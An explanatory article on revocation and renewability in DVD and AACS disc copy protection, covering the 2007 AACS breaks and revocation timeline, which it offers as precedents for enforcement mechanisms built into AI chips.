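# Key revocation and renewability in copy protection and trusted computing as precedents for AI chip governance

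## What do revocation and renewability mean, and why would AI chip rules need them?

Revocation and renewability are two ways to recover after someone breaks the protection on devices customers already have. They matter in copy protection, where film studios and software firms try to stop people from copying what they buy, and in trusted computing, where a computer must prove to an outsider which software it is running. They also come up in AI policy, because several proposals would have AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run large AI models) enforce export controls or safety rules by themselves.

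In all these cases, a device has to enforce a rule against its owner. The owner may want to break the rule, can work on the device for as long as necessary, and can often buy more copies to practise on. The studio, chip maker or government that wrote the rule cannot take the device back. Ross Anderson, who worked on software protection in the 1980s, describes in the textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* how hobbyists, many of them doing it for fun, stripped the protection from one program after another. He concludes that they always succeed eventually, unless some critical part of the program runs where the customer cannot copy it. A designer who accepts this conclusion has to plan for what happens after the protection is broken.

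Revocation means making the rest of a system refuse a key, device or software version that it accepted before. A bank does this when it cancels a stolen card. The thief still has the card, unchanged, but shops refuse it. Renewability is the ability to restore a protection system after a breach by replacing part of it in devices already sold, as when a phone maker sends out an update that fixes a flaw in the lock screen. Revocation is often one step in a renewal, so the two are easy to confuse, but revocation alone doesn't restore service. A customer whose card is cancelled still needs a new one to pay by card again.

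One design for film discs made renewability its main purpose. Each disc would carry its own small protection program for the player to run, so a studio could ship a new defence with every new film. The vendor's account, Rambus' *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2015), says studios could correct even for risks that nobody knew of when the system was designed. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), a favourable review of the same design, makes the more modest claim that the protection on any one film would hold for a limited time, but attackers would have to start again with the next. That could be enough for studios, since piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a release.

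### Keys, signatures and licenses

Nearly all of these systems depend on who holds which secret numbers, called keys. A device key is held by one device, or by all copies of one software product, and proves that the device or product is approved. A disc player, for example, needs one to unlock films. A master key is the system-wide secret from which a licensing body makes all the device keys, so anyone who copies it can make device keys without stealing them from devices.

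Other keys come in pairs. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. With the private key, the holder can compute a number called a digital signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, but the public key doesn't help them forge one. The maker of a games console signs each approved program with a private key, and the console checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered even one character of the program. A signing key is a private key whose signature makes a chip accept firmware or a license.

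A console that works this way contains no signing secret for its owner to steal. But if the owner could replace the maker's public key with his own, the console would accept anything he signed. Designers therefore put the public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the root of trust, which is the part of a device that is fixed at manufacture and on which all later security checks depend.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, such as the code that starts up a graphics card. The owner can usually update it if the maker has signed the update. But version 4's signature remains valid even after version 5 fixes a security flaw in it, so an owner who wants to exploit the flaw could reinstall version 4. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. Once the counter reaches 5, the chip rejects version 4.

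An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the code it is running. Google, for example, uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Google is then the relying party, meaning whoever decides whether to trust a device based on an attestation or key. When an attestation key is revoked, the relying party stops trusting statements signed with it, although the chip can still sign them.

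An operating license is a signed, limited permission that a chip needs in order to keep computing. Software firms used a rough equivalent decades ago. In 1981 Anderson's employer sold retailers stock-control systems that showed a fault number every few months and asked the user to phone technical support. Support staff gave genuine customers a password that re-enabled the system for another few months, and the firm sent a salesperson to anyone else. Anderson writes that a customer who understood the scheme could easily have defeated it, but usually a junior clerk saw the message and phoned. A software director in Scunthorpe, England, wrote a program that froze without regular unlock codes and used it to force payment of a disputed invoice. In 1993 he was convicted of unauthorised modification of a computer system.

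### Five things that may need replacing

How hard it is to recover from a breach depends on what the attacker got hold of. After a breach, or simply after some years, any of these may need replacing:

1. One device's key. Someone extracts the key from a single player and publishes it. The enforcer revokes that key, one owner needs a new one, and everybody else carries on.
2. The software or firmware. A programming error lets owners switch off a check. The maker can write and sign a corrected version, but then has to get it onto the devices, including those whose owners prefer the error.
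3. The master key or signing key. With a leaked master key, anyone can make fresh device keys as fast as the enforcer revokes old ones. With a leaked signing key, anyone can sign firmware or licenses. Recovery means changing what every device accepts.
4. The silicon. The fault lies in the circuits, or in a root of trust that no update can reach. Somebody has to take the chip out and put in another.
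5. The rule itself. The device does exactly what its designers intended, and the intention is out of date. A cap on computing power may have suited one generation of AI models and be wrong for the next.

Replacing a key, the firmware or the chip itself repairs enforcement so that the device applies the same rule again. Amending the rule is a separate change, and it may be necessary even when nothing has broken. A maker that can push signed firmware to fix an error can also push firmware that sets a stricter limit. This is useful to a regulator, but it gives owners some reason to be wary of security fixes.

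### The DVD's player keys

Film studios hardly had to think about amending their rule for the DVD, which was that a player may show a film but may not copy it. Their troubles were all with enforcement. The Content Scramble System (CSS) enforced the rule. The electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba presented it in 1996, and the first discs went on sale in early 1997. These dates come from Judge Kaplan's findings in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the studios' lawsuit over a program that defeated CSS.

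Touretzky (2001), in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, explains the mechanism. He was a computer scientist giving evidence for the defence in another DVD case, so he was not neutral, but the mechanism is not in dispute. The studio encrypts each film file with a title key, and the title keys with a disk key. It then encrypts the disk key separately with each of 409 player keys and puts all the results on the disc. A player that holds any one of these player keys (device keys in the sense above) can decrypt the disk key, then the title keys, then the film.

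Each disc carried many copies of its disk key to allow revocation. Different products had different player keys, so if one product's key leaked, the studios could leave the copy for that key off future discs. That product would be unable to play new films, but the others would work as before.

The Register (1999) reported that Xing Technologies, a subsidiary of the media software firm RealNetworks, had left the key in its software player unprotected. In late September 1999, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms took a licensed player apart, found the CSS algorithm and keys, and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a DVD onto a hard drive. The studios then stopped using the Xing key, as CSS was designed to let them do, and copies of Xing's player that depended on it could not play new films.

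Revoking Xing's key worked, with some disruption to Xing's paying customers, but it restored very little protection. DeCSS's developers claimed to have found more than 170 other keys, and Widescreen Review, a home-cinema magazine, pointed out that many usable keys would remain after Xing's was disabled. Within the year, a weakness in how CSS encrypted the disk key let people recover every player key, according to Touretzky. The studios could in principle have revoked all the keys, but then no existing player would have played new discs. By August 2000, on Kaplan's figures, more than five million American households owned a player.

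By then the player keys hardly mattered. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, dated 8 November, showed that the cipher was so weak that the films would be exposed even if every player kept its keys secret. By 2001 a program could work out a title key from the encrypted film in under a minute without using a player key, so the studios could not stop it by revoking keys. They needed a new cipher. Software players could perhaps have received one in an update, but standalone players had the old cipher built in, and the studios had to press discs that those players could read. A new cipher also could not protect the discs already sold, which by mid-2000 covered over 4,000 titles in the United States alone.

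Independent Security Evaluators later set out two conditions for revoking devices one at a time. Breaking a device must be rare or costly, and the enforcer must know which device to revoke. With Xing, the studios knew which key to revoke because people were posting it in public, and the *Wall Street Journal* eventually printed it, but breaks were not rare. CSS also gave every player of a model the same keys, so revoking them affected every owner of that model, honest or not. AACS, its successor for high-definition discs, gives each player its own set. Keys also could not prevent all copying. The earliest programs for copying DVDs, which predated DeCSS, captured the picture from the computer's video card while a licensed player was showing the film.

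The studios also sued. In January 2000, Judge Kaplan barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS, and by July the magazine's website was linking to nearly five hundred other sites that claimed to offer the program.

### What AI chips would have to do

Proposals for AI chips are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as ways of advancing AI policy goals through functions built into the hardware. A chip might attest to its use by signing a report of a training run's total computation with a private key that its owner cannot read. It might attest to its location by signing replies to servers in known places, since the delay of each reply limits how far away the chip can be. It might require an operating license that expires after a set amount of work, and then slow down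 or stop until the owner gets another. Its firmware might limit, for instance, how many chips can exchange data at high speed, because training the largest models takes many chips working together. CNAS sketches a security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware and, where necessary, its operating license were up to date. Many of the components already exist in commercial chips, but their makers did not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

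A chip sold under such a scheme could easily outlive the rule it was sold with. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts that the United States imposed sweeping export controls on AI chips in October 2022, tightened them in October 2023 and had expanded them again by December 2024, so the rules would have changed twice during the life of a chip sold at the end of 2022. A fixed cap on the number of connected chips also becomes looser over time, because chips and algorithms improve and a given AI capability takes less hardware each year. CNAS therefore wants limits that the exporter can adjust after sale, so that one approach is not locked in for a whole generation of hardware. Makers also need to be able to update chips after sale to repair flaws. O'Gara and colleagues point out that attackers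 have to begin again if each new generation closes the holes of the last, so a short working life helps somewhat. But it doesn't protect the chips already installed. On the three-year assumption, a flaw found a year after sale would remain in use for two more years unless the maker can fix it in place.

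## How does AACS shut out a compromised disc player?

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects films on HD DVD and Blu-ray, the two high-definition disc formats that followed the DVD. Eight companies developed it, including IBM, Intel, Sony and Disney. Like CSS, it puts many encrypted copies of one key on each disc, but it replaces the weak CSS cipher with AES, a published standard. The licensing authority, AACS LA, issues the keys and decides which to revoke. The general part of its specification, *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012), sets the goal of revoking individual devices instead of whole models.

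AACS can revoke a single player without storing a separate encrypted copy of the key for every player. It numbers its players with 31 bits, which allows for just over two billion of them, whereas CSS has 409 player keys. At 16 bytes each, copies for all of them would fill about 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold. AACS needs only a few hundred copies when no player is revoked, and at most two more for each revoked player.

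### From the disc to the film

A manufacturer builds a set of secret device keys into each player. The set is typically unique to that player, although the license also allows several products to share one. Each disc carries a media key block, a file that the authority computes and signs. When someone inserts a disc, the player works through a chain of keys, which AACS LA's *Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012) lays out:

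1. The player looks in the media key block for the entry that applies to it. Each entry names a group of players and contains the media key, encrypted for that group alone.
2. From one of its device keys, the player calculates the group's processing key.
3. With the processing key it decrypts the entry and obtains the media key. All players that the authority has not revoked end up with the same media key, whichever entry they used.
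4. It combines the media key with the volume identifier, a number that the factory records on the disc in a way that home recorders cannot copy. The result decrypts the title key.
5. The title key decrypts the film.

A thief gains more from a key near the start of this chain. A title key opens one film. A media key opens the discs that were made with it, and a processing key opens every disc with an entry for that group, which can mean a great many films. A full set of device keys opens any disc pressed before the authority revokes the set. (With anything other than the title key, the thief also needs the disc's volume identifier.)

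To revoke a player, the authority issues a new media key block with no entry that applies to that player, and factories press the block onto new film discs. The revoked player cannot calculate the media key for those discs. Its maker decides what the owner sees when this happens, and AACS LA suggests a diagnostic code for a service technician. AACS LA expects revocation to be common for software players, because out-of-date versions may be revoked, and it asks makers to make the update as seamless as possible. The updated program can play new discs again, but the owner of a standalone player may have no such update to install.

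This is probably why AACS treats the two kinds of player differently. Standalone players that cannot renew themselves must use device keys that yield only an intermediate number, which they need further data from the disc to turn into the media key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained the effect in slides for a 2007 talk at an event of the CCC, a German hackers' association. PC drives do not read the extra data, and perhaps cannot, so keys taken from a standalone player would not work in a PC program. Pirates would have to attack software players instead, whose makers can send out replacements.

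Revocation needs no network connection. The designers assumed a player that remembers nothing from one disc to the next and receives new information only from the discs its owner buys. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, conclude that the disc must therefore carry the current state of revocation. If the authority revokes a player while it sits unused for five years, the player will not play the first new film its owner tries. Because every new disc has to account for every revocation still in force, the length of the media key block matters a good deal.

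### One entry for seven players

A method called subset difference keeps the block short. Naor and colleagues published it in 2001, and Bhattacherjee and Sarkar write in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm* that its use in AACS made it the most popular scheme of its kind.

In a system with only eight players, the players would be arranged like the draw of a knockout tournament. One junction joins players 1 and 2, the next joins 3 and 4, and so on. Above these, one junction joins players 1 to 4, another joins 5 to 8, and the top junction joins all eight. Each entry in the media key block covers all the players under one junction except those under a lower junction, or except a single player.

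| Revoked players | Groups that cover the rest | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 8 without 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 to 8 without 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 to 4 without 3; 5 to 8 without 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 without 1; 3 and 4 without 3; 1 to 8 without 1 to 4 | 3 |

If player 3 is revoked, a single subset difference entry covers the other seven players. A simpler method in the same paper can use only whole branches of the tree, so it would need three entries (for player 4, for players 1 and 2, and for players 5 to 8). To exclude one player from a tree of two billion, the simpler method would need 31 entries, while subset difference would still need one. Excluding neighbouring players together, such as players 3 and 4, also takes few entries. An authority that gives a manufacturer a complete branch of the tree can therefore revoke all that manufacturer's players by adding very few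 entries.

In general, $r$ revoked players never require more than $2r-1$ entries. To build the list, the authority picks two revoked players whose common junction has no other revoked player beneath it. At most two entries cover everyone else under that junction. The authority then treats the whole branch as a single revoked player and repeats the step. Each round adds at most two entries and leaves one fewer revoked player, so after $r-1$ rounds there are at most $2(r-1)$ entries and one revoked player left. One last entry covers everyone else, for a total of at most $2r-1$. The last row of the table reaches this limit, with three entries for two revoked players.

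Revocation usually takes fewer entries than that. Naor and colleagues prove that revoking $r$ players scattered at random takes at most $1.38r$ entries on average, and their simulations gave about $1.25r$. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 entries per revocation. An entry takes 21 bytes, so each revoked player adds roughly 27 bytes to the disc, and a megabyte can hold the entries for about 37,000 revoked players. Players must be able to process blocks larger than a megabyte. DVD-Audio discs set aside three megabytes for revocation data. Naor and colleagues calculated that the older scheme in use on those discs could revoke about 10,000 devices in that space, and that theirs could revoke about 250,000.

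### The keys a player does not have

The other seven players must be able to read the entry for "everyone except player 3", but player 3 must not, even though the authority handed out all the keys before it knew which player would be compromised. AACS meets this requirement by giving each player the means to calculate every other player's secret but not its own.

The authority assigns a random secret number to the top of the tree. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, uses that number to produce secrets for the two junctions directly below. The same function produces the secrets below those, down to the individual players. Anyone who has a junction's secret can therefore calculate every secret beneath it, but none above it.

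Player 3 receives the secrets of the branches that split off from its path to the top, which are player 4, the junction of players 1 and 2, and the junction of players 5 to 8. It receives none of the secrets on the path itself, so it can calculate every other player's secret but not its own. To revoke player 3, the authority encrypts the media key with a processing key made from player 3's secret, which every player except player 3 can calculate. Player 1, for example, holds the secret for the junction of players 3 and 4, runs the function once to get player 3's secret, and derives the processing key from that.

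If players 3 and 6 are both revoked, that key would be useless, because player 6 can calculate player 3's secret. The authority avoids this by also giving each smaller branch its own independent system of secrets, generated from a separate random number. For "1 to 4 without 3" it uses the system for the branch of players 1 to 4, in which players 5 to 8 have no secrets. Players 3 and 6 could not open the disc even if they pooled everything they hold.

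Each player has to store secrets for every branch it belongs to. For player 3 this means three for the whole tree, two for the branch of players 1 to 4 and one for the pair 3 and 4, plus a separate key for discs on which nobody is revoked. With these seven keys it can open an entry for any of the 17 possible groups that include it. For a tree of depth $d$, meaning $2^d$ players, the number of stored keys is

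$$\tfrac{1}{2}d^2+\tfrac{1}{2}d+1.$$

A depth of 3 gives seven keys. A depth of 22 gives 254, one more than the 253 device keys that AACS LA specifies for each player.

A reader's comment under CITP's *AACS*, a February 2007 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains the missing key. According to the comment, AACS divides its 31-level tree into separate subtrees of depth 22 and leaves one place in each subtree unassigned. The authority treats that place as revoked from the start, so every disc has at least one revoked place and no player needs the extra key, which leaves $22\times23/2=253$ keys. The layout also implies $2^{31-22}=512$ subtrees of about four million places each. A blog comment is weak evidence by itself, but the post reports that every disc then on sale listed 512 processing keys, which is what this layout would produce.

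Dividing the tree into 512 subtrees uses more disc space but less memory in the player. With a single tree of all 31 levels, each player would need about 500 keys. With 512 subtrees, it needs half as many, but even a disc with no real revocations needs 512 entries, or about 11 kilobytes. For $r$ revoked players, the disc needs at most $512+2r$ entries, which is still very little on a disc that holds a film.

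### Lists for drives and player programs

On a PC, the disc drive and the program that plays the film come from different makers, and either could be compromised. AACS gives each of them a certificate signed by the authority and a matching private key. The program needs the volume identifier to calculate the title key, and the drive sends it only after the two have checked each other's certificates. The drive also checks the program's number against a host revocation list ("host" is the specification's word for the PC and its player software), and the program checks the drive's number against a drive revocation list.

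These lists also travel on the discs, inside the media key block. Unlike device-key revocation, they depend on stored data, so AACS LA requires the drive to store the newest host list it has encountered and the program to store the newest drive list. Each list has a signed version number, and an older list never replaces a newer one, much like rollback protection for firmware. Once a drive reads a single new film whose list revokes a program, it refuses that program for old films as well. An owner can keep the drive on its old list indefinitely by never inserting a new disc.

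Drives also have limited memory. A drive has to store only the first 32 kilobytes of the list, enough for about 4,000 entries, although one entry can cover up to 65,536 consecutive numbers. Players keep a third list, of revoked discs. A factory needs the authority's signature on each film it presses under AACS. If the authority later withdraws the signature, players that have stored the newer list refuse to play the disc.

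### Tracing a copy to its player

People who publish stolen device keys show AACS LA which keys to revoke. A more careful group would keep the keys private and run a server that gives out title keys or decrypted films, which AACS LA calls an anonymous attack. This is more expensive and legally riskier than publishing device keys, since somebody has to keep the server running. But the title keys and films don't reveal which player they came from, because every player calculates the same media key and would normally arrive at the same title key.

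Sequence keys are meant to help the authority identify which player was used to copy a film. The studio prepares several versions of certain moments in the film, encrypts them with different keys and puts them all on the disc. The EFF's examples of differences between versions are a twinkle in a character's eye and a slightly different camera angle, which would survive if someone re-encoded the film. Each player uses its sequence keys to calculate one of up to 1,024 variants of the media key, so it can decrypt only one combination of versions. When a copy turns up on the internet, the authority can check which versions it contains and rule out the players that could not have produced it.

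One film narrows the search to about one player in 1,024, or about two million of the two billion possible players. If the authority reshuffled the variants for each film and the pirates always used the same player, a second film would leave about 2,000 candidates, a third would leave two, and a fourth would probably identify the player. But pirates could combine several players. The EFF pointed out that tracing a larger coalition takes more of these marks in the film, that 1,024 variants are not many, and that a large enough coalition might be able to frame an innocent owner.

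The sequence keys come from a table with 256 columns and up to 65,536 rows, and each player gets one key from every column. Thousands of players may share a key, so the authority cannot simply disable the keys that a traced player holds. It can exclude the combination, because no two players have many keys in common. A player whose key in the first column is not compromised gets the right answer immediately. The others, including uncompromised players that share a compromised key, get a link to a second column, where most of the uncompromised players have a good key. The authority adds columns until only compromised players are left, and those get a zero. This works for a large but finite number of attacks. Newer players use a unified media key block instead, which attaches the variants to the entries of the subset-difference tree and, according to AACS LA, has practically unlimited capacity.

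The authority was slow to use any of this. CITP had not seen or heard of any disc with sequence keys by February 2007, when an outsider published a processing key. Processing keys allowed a cruder form of tracing. Each player could calculate exactly one of the 512 on the disc, so the published key narrowed the source of the leak to about 0.2% of possible players. But the authority had used the same 512 on every disc, so that one key worked on every disc on the market. Varying the groups of players that shared a key from film to film would have forced the attacker to extract and publish more keys, and each would have narrowed the search further. CITP could not explain why the authority had not done so. One reader suggested that the studios' production software wasn't ready, and another that there was little to trace when all the hackers were known to be using the same two software players.

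### Old discs and unknown players

Nobody can change the media key block on a disc after the factory has pressed it. If the authority revokes a set of device keys in March, the films pressed in February still contain an entry for that set. The owner of a revoked player can therefore keep watching those films, but anyone with a copy of the stolen keys can still decrypt them too. The host revocation list does apply to old discs, but only in drives that have read a newer disc. Once someone has decrypted a film and put it online, viewers need no AACS key to watch it. Naor and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside. They wanted to stop pirates from using the studios' own distribution channel, and left any channel the pirates built themselves to other measures.

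The authority also cannot revoke a player's keys until it has identified them. Tracing can identify them only if the authority has prepared the discs for it and the pirates release enough material to analyse. Even then, tracing identifies only a set of keys, and if all copies of a software player share that set, revoking it cuts off every customer who has not updated. If someone extracts a player's keys and decrypts films only for private use, the authority has nothing to trace, and new discs will continue to carry an entry that those keys can open.

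## What happened when AACS revocation was used?

AACS LA first used revocation on film discs in May 2007, about thirteen months after the first HD DVDs went on sale. It took a hundred days to revoke one leaked key, and by then a company in Antigua could already copy the discs that carried the revocation.

### From title keys to device keys

In late December 2006 an anonymous programmer, Muslix64, released BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypts an HD DVD once the user supplies that film's key. Two Princeton computer scientists, Ed Felten and Alex Halderman, were then writing a series of posts on AACS for CITP's blog, Freedom to Tinker. The first, *AACS Decryption Code Released*, described the program as of little importance by itself but the first step in the meltdown of AACS.

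People soon began posting title keys online. CDRinfo's *AACS Confirms Hacks on high-definition DVD players* (2007) reports that AACS LA confirmed on 25 January 2007 that hackers had obtained title keys through flaws in player software, and that decrypted films were circulating. The damage was still limited, because each key decrypted only one film, the files were very large, and writable high-definition discs were expensive. AACS LA's statement, which appears in Stereophile's *AACS We Have Not Been Hacked*, blamed player makers who had not followed the security rules in their licenses. Muslix64 replied that the players are part of the system, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

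On 11 February a member of the Doom9 video forum, writing as Arnezami, published the processing key that opened every disc then on sale. Halderman noted on Freedom to Tinker that week that nobody had yet exposed any device keys. On 24 February another Doom9 member posted the device keys of WinDVD 8, Corel's disc-playing software for PCs. The security writer Bruce Schneier had pointed out in *More AACS Cracking* (2007) that the designers had expected such breaks and built in ways to protect future films, so the important question now was how well the system recovered.

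### A hundred days

Recovery required the makers of the affected programs to give customers a new version with new keys, and then required the studios to sell discs that the old keys could not unlock.

| Date in 2007 | Event | Days since the processing key leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Arnezami publishes the processing key | 0 |
| 24 February | WinDVD's device keys appear on Doom9 | 13 |
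| 6 April | Corel releases the new WinDVD | 54 |
| 17 May | SlySoft's copying program handles the new discs | 95 |
| 22 May | The new discs go on sale | 100 |
| 23 May | A processing key for the new discs is public | 101 |

Much of the delay was contractual. Halderman explains in Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* that AACS LA's license promised player makers ninety days' notice before it revoked their keys, so that they could update their products. Unless the makers agreed to a shorter period, AACS LA must have given notice by 21 February, ninety days before 22 May. That was within ten days of the first leak and before WinDVD's device keys were public.

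Felten gave a different reason for the delay in April, in Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). AACS LA could issue new keys quickly, but if Corel had put them into the old program, attackers could have repeated their earlier analysis and extracted the new keys at once. Corel had to restructure the program so that attackers would need to start again. One reader objected that commercial tools can easily disguise a program, and attributed the delay instead to coordinating studios, software makers and disc factories. The dates are consistent with both explanations. The new WinDVD was ready on day 54, and no disc required it until 46 days later. Halderman thought mastering and shipping the discs would take at least several weeks, even with no notice period.

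The revocation itself worked, and customers who got the new discs a few days early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer opened them. But on 17 May SlySoft, the Antiguan company, updated its copying program AnyDVD to handle these discs too. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others. Princeton CITP expected AACS LA to identify the player by examining AnyDVD, but the ninety days would then start again, and every disc in the shops would remain copyable in the meantime. By 23 May someone had also posted a processing key for the new discs in a comment on CITP's blog. SlySoft's customers could therefore copy the new discs from the day they went on sale, and everyone else could do so about a day later.

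Richard Doherty, a Microsoft director who worked closely with AACS LA, nevertheless said he had complete faith in the protection, according to *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007). Later key blocks lasted for very different lengths of time. According to records hobbyists kept on their forums, the one on discs from early April 2008 lasted five days and the one from late August 2008 lasted less than a day, but two that followed that autumn lasted about six months. AACS LA was still issuing new key blocks in 2022.

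### Which players lost their keys?

Accounts from April 2007 disagree about which programs had their keys revoked. Princeton CITP named "WinDVD and probably others". Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) described the WinDVD update and said a similar one for CyberLink's PowerDVD, the other main player program, was likely to come next. CDRinfo's *AACS Under Attack* reported that AACS LA had revoked the keys of both, although CyberLink had not yet released its update. In one undated copy of its own notice, AACS LA says only that it had acted to expire the keys of "specific implementations", and links to Corel alone. But a copy on the Greek forum AVClub.gr, which dates the notice to 16 April, links to updates for both programs.

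AACS LA probably expired the keys of both WinDVD and PowerDVD, and the accounts probably differ because Corel's update came out first. Corel confirmed the expiry for WinDVD in a customer message of 6 April, which matome reposted in *Mandatory WinDVD software patch* (2007). The evidence for PowerDVD is indirect. AACS LA had no obvious reason to send PowerDVD's customers for new keys if the old ones would stay valid. CyberLink had insisted in January that nobody could have used PowerDVD in the first breach, but in early March a Doom9 member posted the private key PowerDVD used to identify itself to disc drives. That leak alone would have been grounds for replacing the key.

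### Why software players were the weak point

A program running on an ordinary PC cannot keep a secret from the PC's owner for long. BetaNews' *HD DVD User Claims to Have Bypassed AACS Encryption* explained that stronger encryption does not help, because the program must hold the decrypted film in the computer's memory, at least briefly, to show it. The keys have to be in memory too. For this reason, CyberLink later moved PowerDVD's keys into SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors.

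Copies of WinDVD shared keys, so after a leak AACS LA could not revoke the attacker's copy without revoking everyone's. Jon Healey of the Los Angeles Times, whom the EFF quoted with approval, called software revocation "a blunt instrument" that would affect every user of WinDVD and PowerDVD, whether or not they had ever traded a pirated film.

Honest users therefore had to install the new version of WinDVD and new firmware for their disc drives, which they had to get from the drive maker or the PC maker, according to Digital Trends' *Corel Mandates WinDVD Update*. Users who didn't install the updates could lose the ability to play old films as well as new ones, once the drive had read the new discs' list of revoked programs.

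Separately, in April, Doom9 members defeated the drive's check on programs. They modified the firmware of the HD DVD drive that Microsoft sold for its Xbox 360, so that the drive gave out a disc's volume identifier without checking the requesting program. The WinDVD update still served a purpose, because decrypting a new film takes a device key or processing key that AACS LA has not revoked, even with a drive that ignores the list of revoked programs. Several news sites reported that the modification made the update pointless, but sceptics among the readers of Princeton CITP's post correctly disputed this. AACS LA could have revoked the drive model, but CDRinfo thought this dangerous because the drive's owners were the new format's earliest customers.

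Revocation is better suited to hardware players with individual keys, as long as a break is hard to repeat. Independent Security Evaluators warned in 2005 that repeating one might be easy. Once someone has broken one player, breaking others of the same model may take little effort, and an attacker can buy another each time AACS LA revokes one. AACS LA would then have to choose between revoking players one by one, revoking the whole model, including the players of honest owners, and doing nothing. It was in this position with WinDVD, except that WinDVD's owners could download a replacement.

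### What to do with a stolen key

In January 2007, before any processing key or device key was public, Felten and Halderman began to work out how attackers and AACS LA would respond to each other. Halderman described for CITP several ways an attacker can use device keys extracted from a player.

An attacker who has extracted keys can publish them, which lets people decrypt every disc already on sale but shows AACS LA which keys to revoke. AACS LA's best response is to revoke them as fast as it can.

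An attacker can also keep the device keys secret and publish only title keys. This unlocks fewer films, but if the discs are not prepared for tracing, AACS LA may not find out which player the attacker is using.

Someone who has extracted a player's keys can also run a server that returns the title key when users send in the header data from a disc. Cryptographers call such a server an oracle. AACS LA can trace the keys by sending the server a fake header that only half of all players could decrypt. If the server answers, its keys belong to that half, and if not, they belong to the other. Repeating the test would identify one player among two billion in at most 31 queries. Readers proposed a server with three sets of keys that answers only if all three work, and Halderman replied that this would make tracing about three times slower. Another reader made a better objection, about the published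 proof that tracing always succeeds. The proof assumes that the server doesn't remember earlier queries and can't recognise a test. A real operator could compare each header with those on discs in the shops, and refuse or delay answering any that didn't match. Halderman also expected operators to limit who could send queries.

AACS LA may do better not to revoke keys that an attacker is keeping secret, even when it knows what they are. Halderman argued in another CITP post that secrecy is useful to the attacker only while the keys still work on new discs. Once AACS LA revokes them, the attacker has no reason not to publish them, and publication permanently allows anyone to decrypt every older disc. If AACS LA doesn't revoke them, the attacker continues to release title keys for some films and the others stay protected. Halderman therefore expected AACS LA to show restraint, and expected attackers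 who understood this to release title keys just slowly enough to avoid provoking revocation.

How much this matters depends on what old films are worth. A reader answered that studios earn most of a film's revenue in the first days and weeks, so AACS LA would give up the old discs to protect the new ones. The events of 2007 did not settle the question, because Arnezami published his key before AACS LA had revoked anything, and after that, holding off on revocation could not keep the old discs' secrets safe.

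### Felten's model of the contest

In another post for CITP, Felten modeled how much of the extra revenue that AACS brings studios they could keep. In his model, this revenue peaks on the day a film comes out and then decays exponentially, with a time constant of $L$ days. Attackers break a new player at random times, every $C$ days on average. They can use it to decrypt every disc already on sale, but AACS LA then revokes it, so they need another to decrypt later discs.

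The result is easiest to see if attackers use each break immediately. Suppose the next one comes $T$ days after a film's release. The studio has by then collected a share $1-e^{-T/L}$ of what protection was worth on that film. Averaged over all the possible waiting times, the share is

$$\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Felten's more patient attackers hold back a new break until a certain time after the last revocation, so that it opens more new films. He found that if both sides play optimally, the studios keep about this same share.

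He had no good data for either number but guessed that $C$ would be measured in weeks and $L$ in months. If $C$ is three weeks and $L$ is three months, the studios keep about 19% of the value of protection. One reader looked at a chart of the ten best-selling DVDs, found that none had been on it for more than five weeks, and suggested that $L$ was only two or three weeks. If $L$ is three weeks and $C$ is unchanged, the studios keep half.

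The model assumes that AACS LA revokes a broken player at once, which leaves out the delay that mattered most in practice. In 2007 revocation took a hundred days, and every film released in that time could be decrypted from the start. If attackers can break the next player faster than AACS LA can revoke the last one, they always have a working key and the studios keep almost nothing. CITP told a reader in January that attackers would rarely stockpile broken players, because they would rarely find several in quick succession. But SlySoft did stockpile within four months. It had no use for another key while the leaked ones still worked, so it lost nothing by holding one back.

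Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, also objected that the model seems to assume all revenue stops when somebody announces a break, which had not happened with DVDs. This is not quite fair, since Felten counts only the revenue that depends on protection. A reader of the original post made a stronger version of this objection. Anyone could break CSS immediately, so $C$ was zero and by the formula CSS was worth nothing, yet studios kept using it. The reader thought that legal risk and inconvenience deter many people who could copy a disc, and Felten's formula has no term for either.

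In April, after the new WinDVD came out, Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, guessed that attackers would have its keys within about three weeks. If they could keep up that pace, he wrote, AACS LA would be nearly as well off leaving the extracted keys valid. Nobody can check the guess exactly, because SlySoft did not say when it extracted its key, and there were no discs to test a key on until mid-May.

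### A new defence on each disc

Cryptography Research, a San Francisco security firm, had offered the studios a different method of recovery, Self-Protecting Digital Content (SPDC), in which each disc carries its own small protection program. The firm therefore had a commercial interest in showing that key revocation was not enough. The fullest argument for that view is the 2005 evaluation by Independent Security Evaluators, consultants who did not design SPDC but firmly supported the designers' position.

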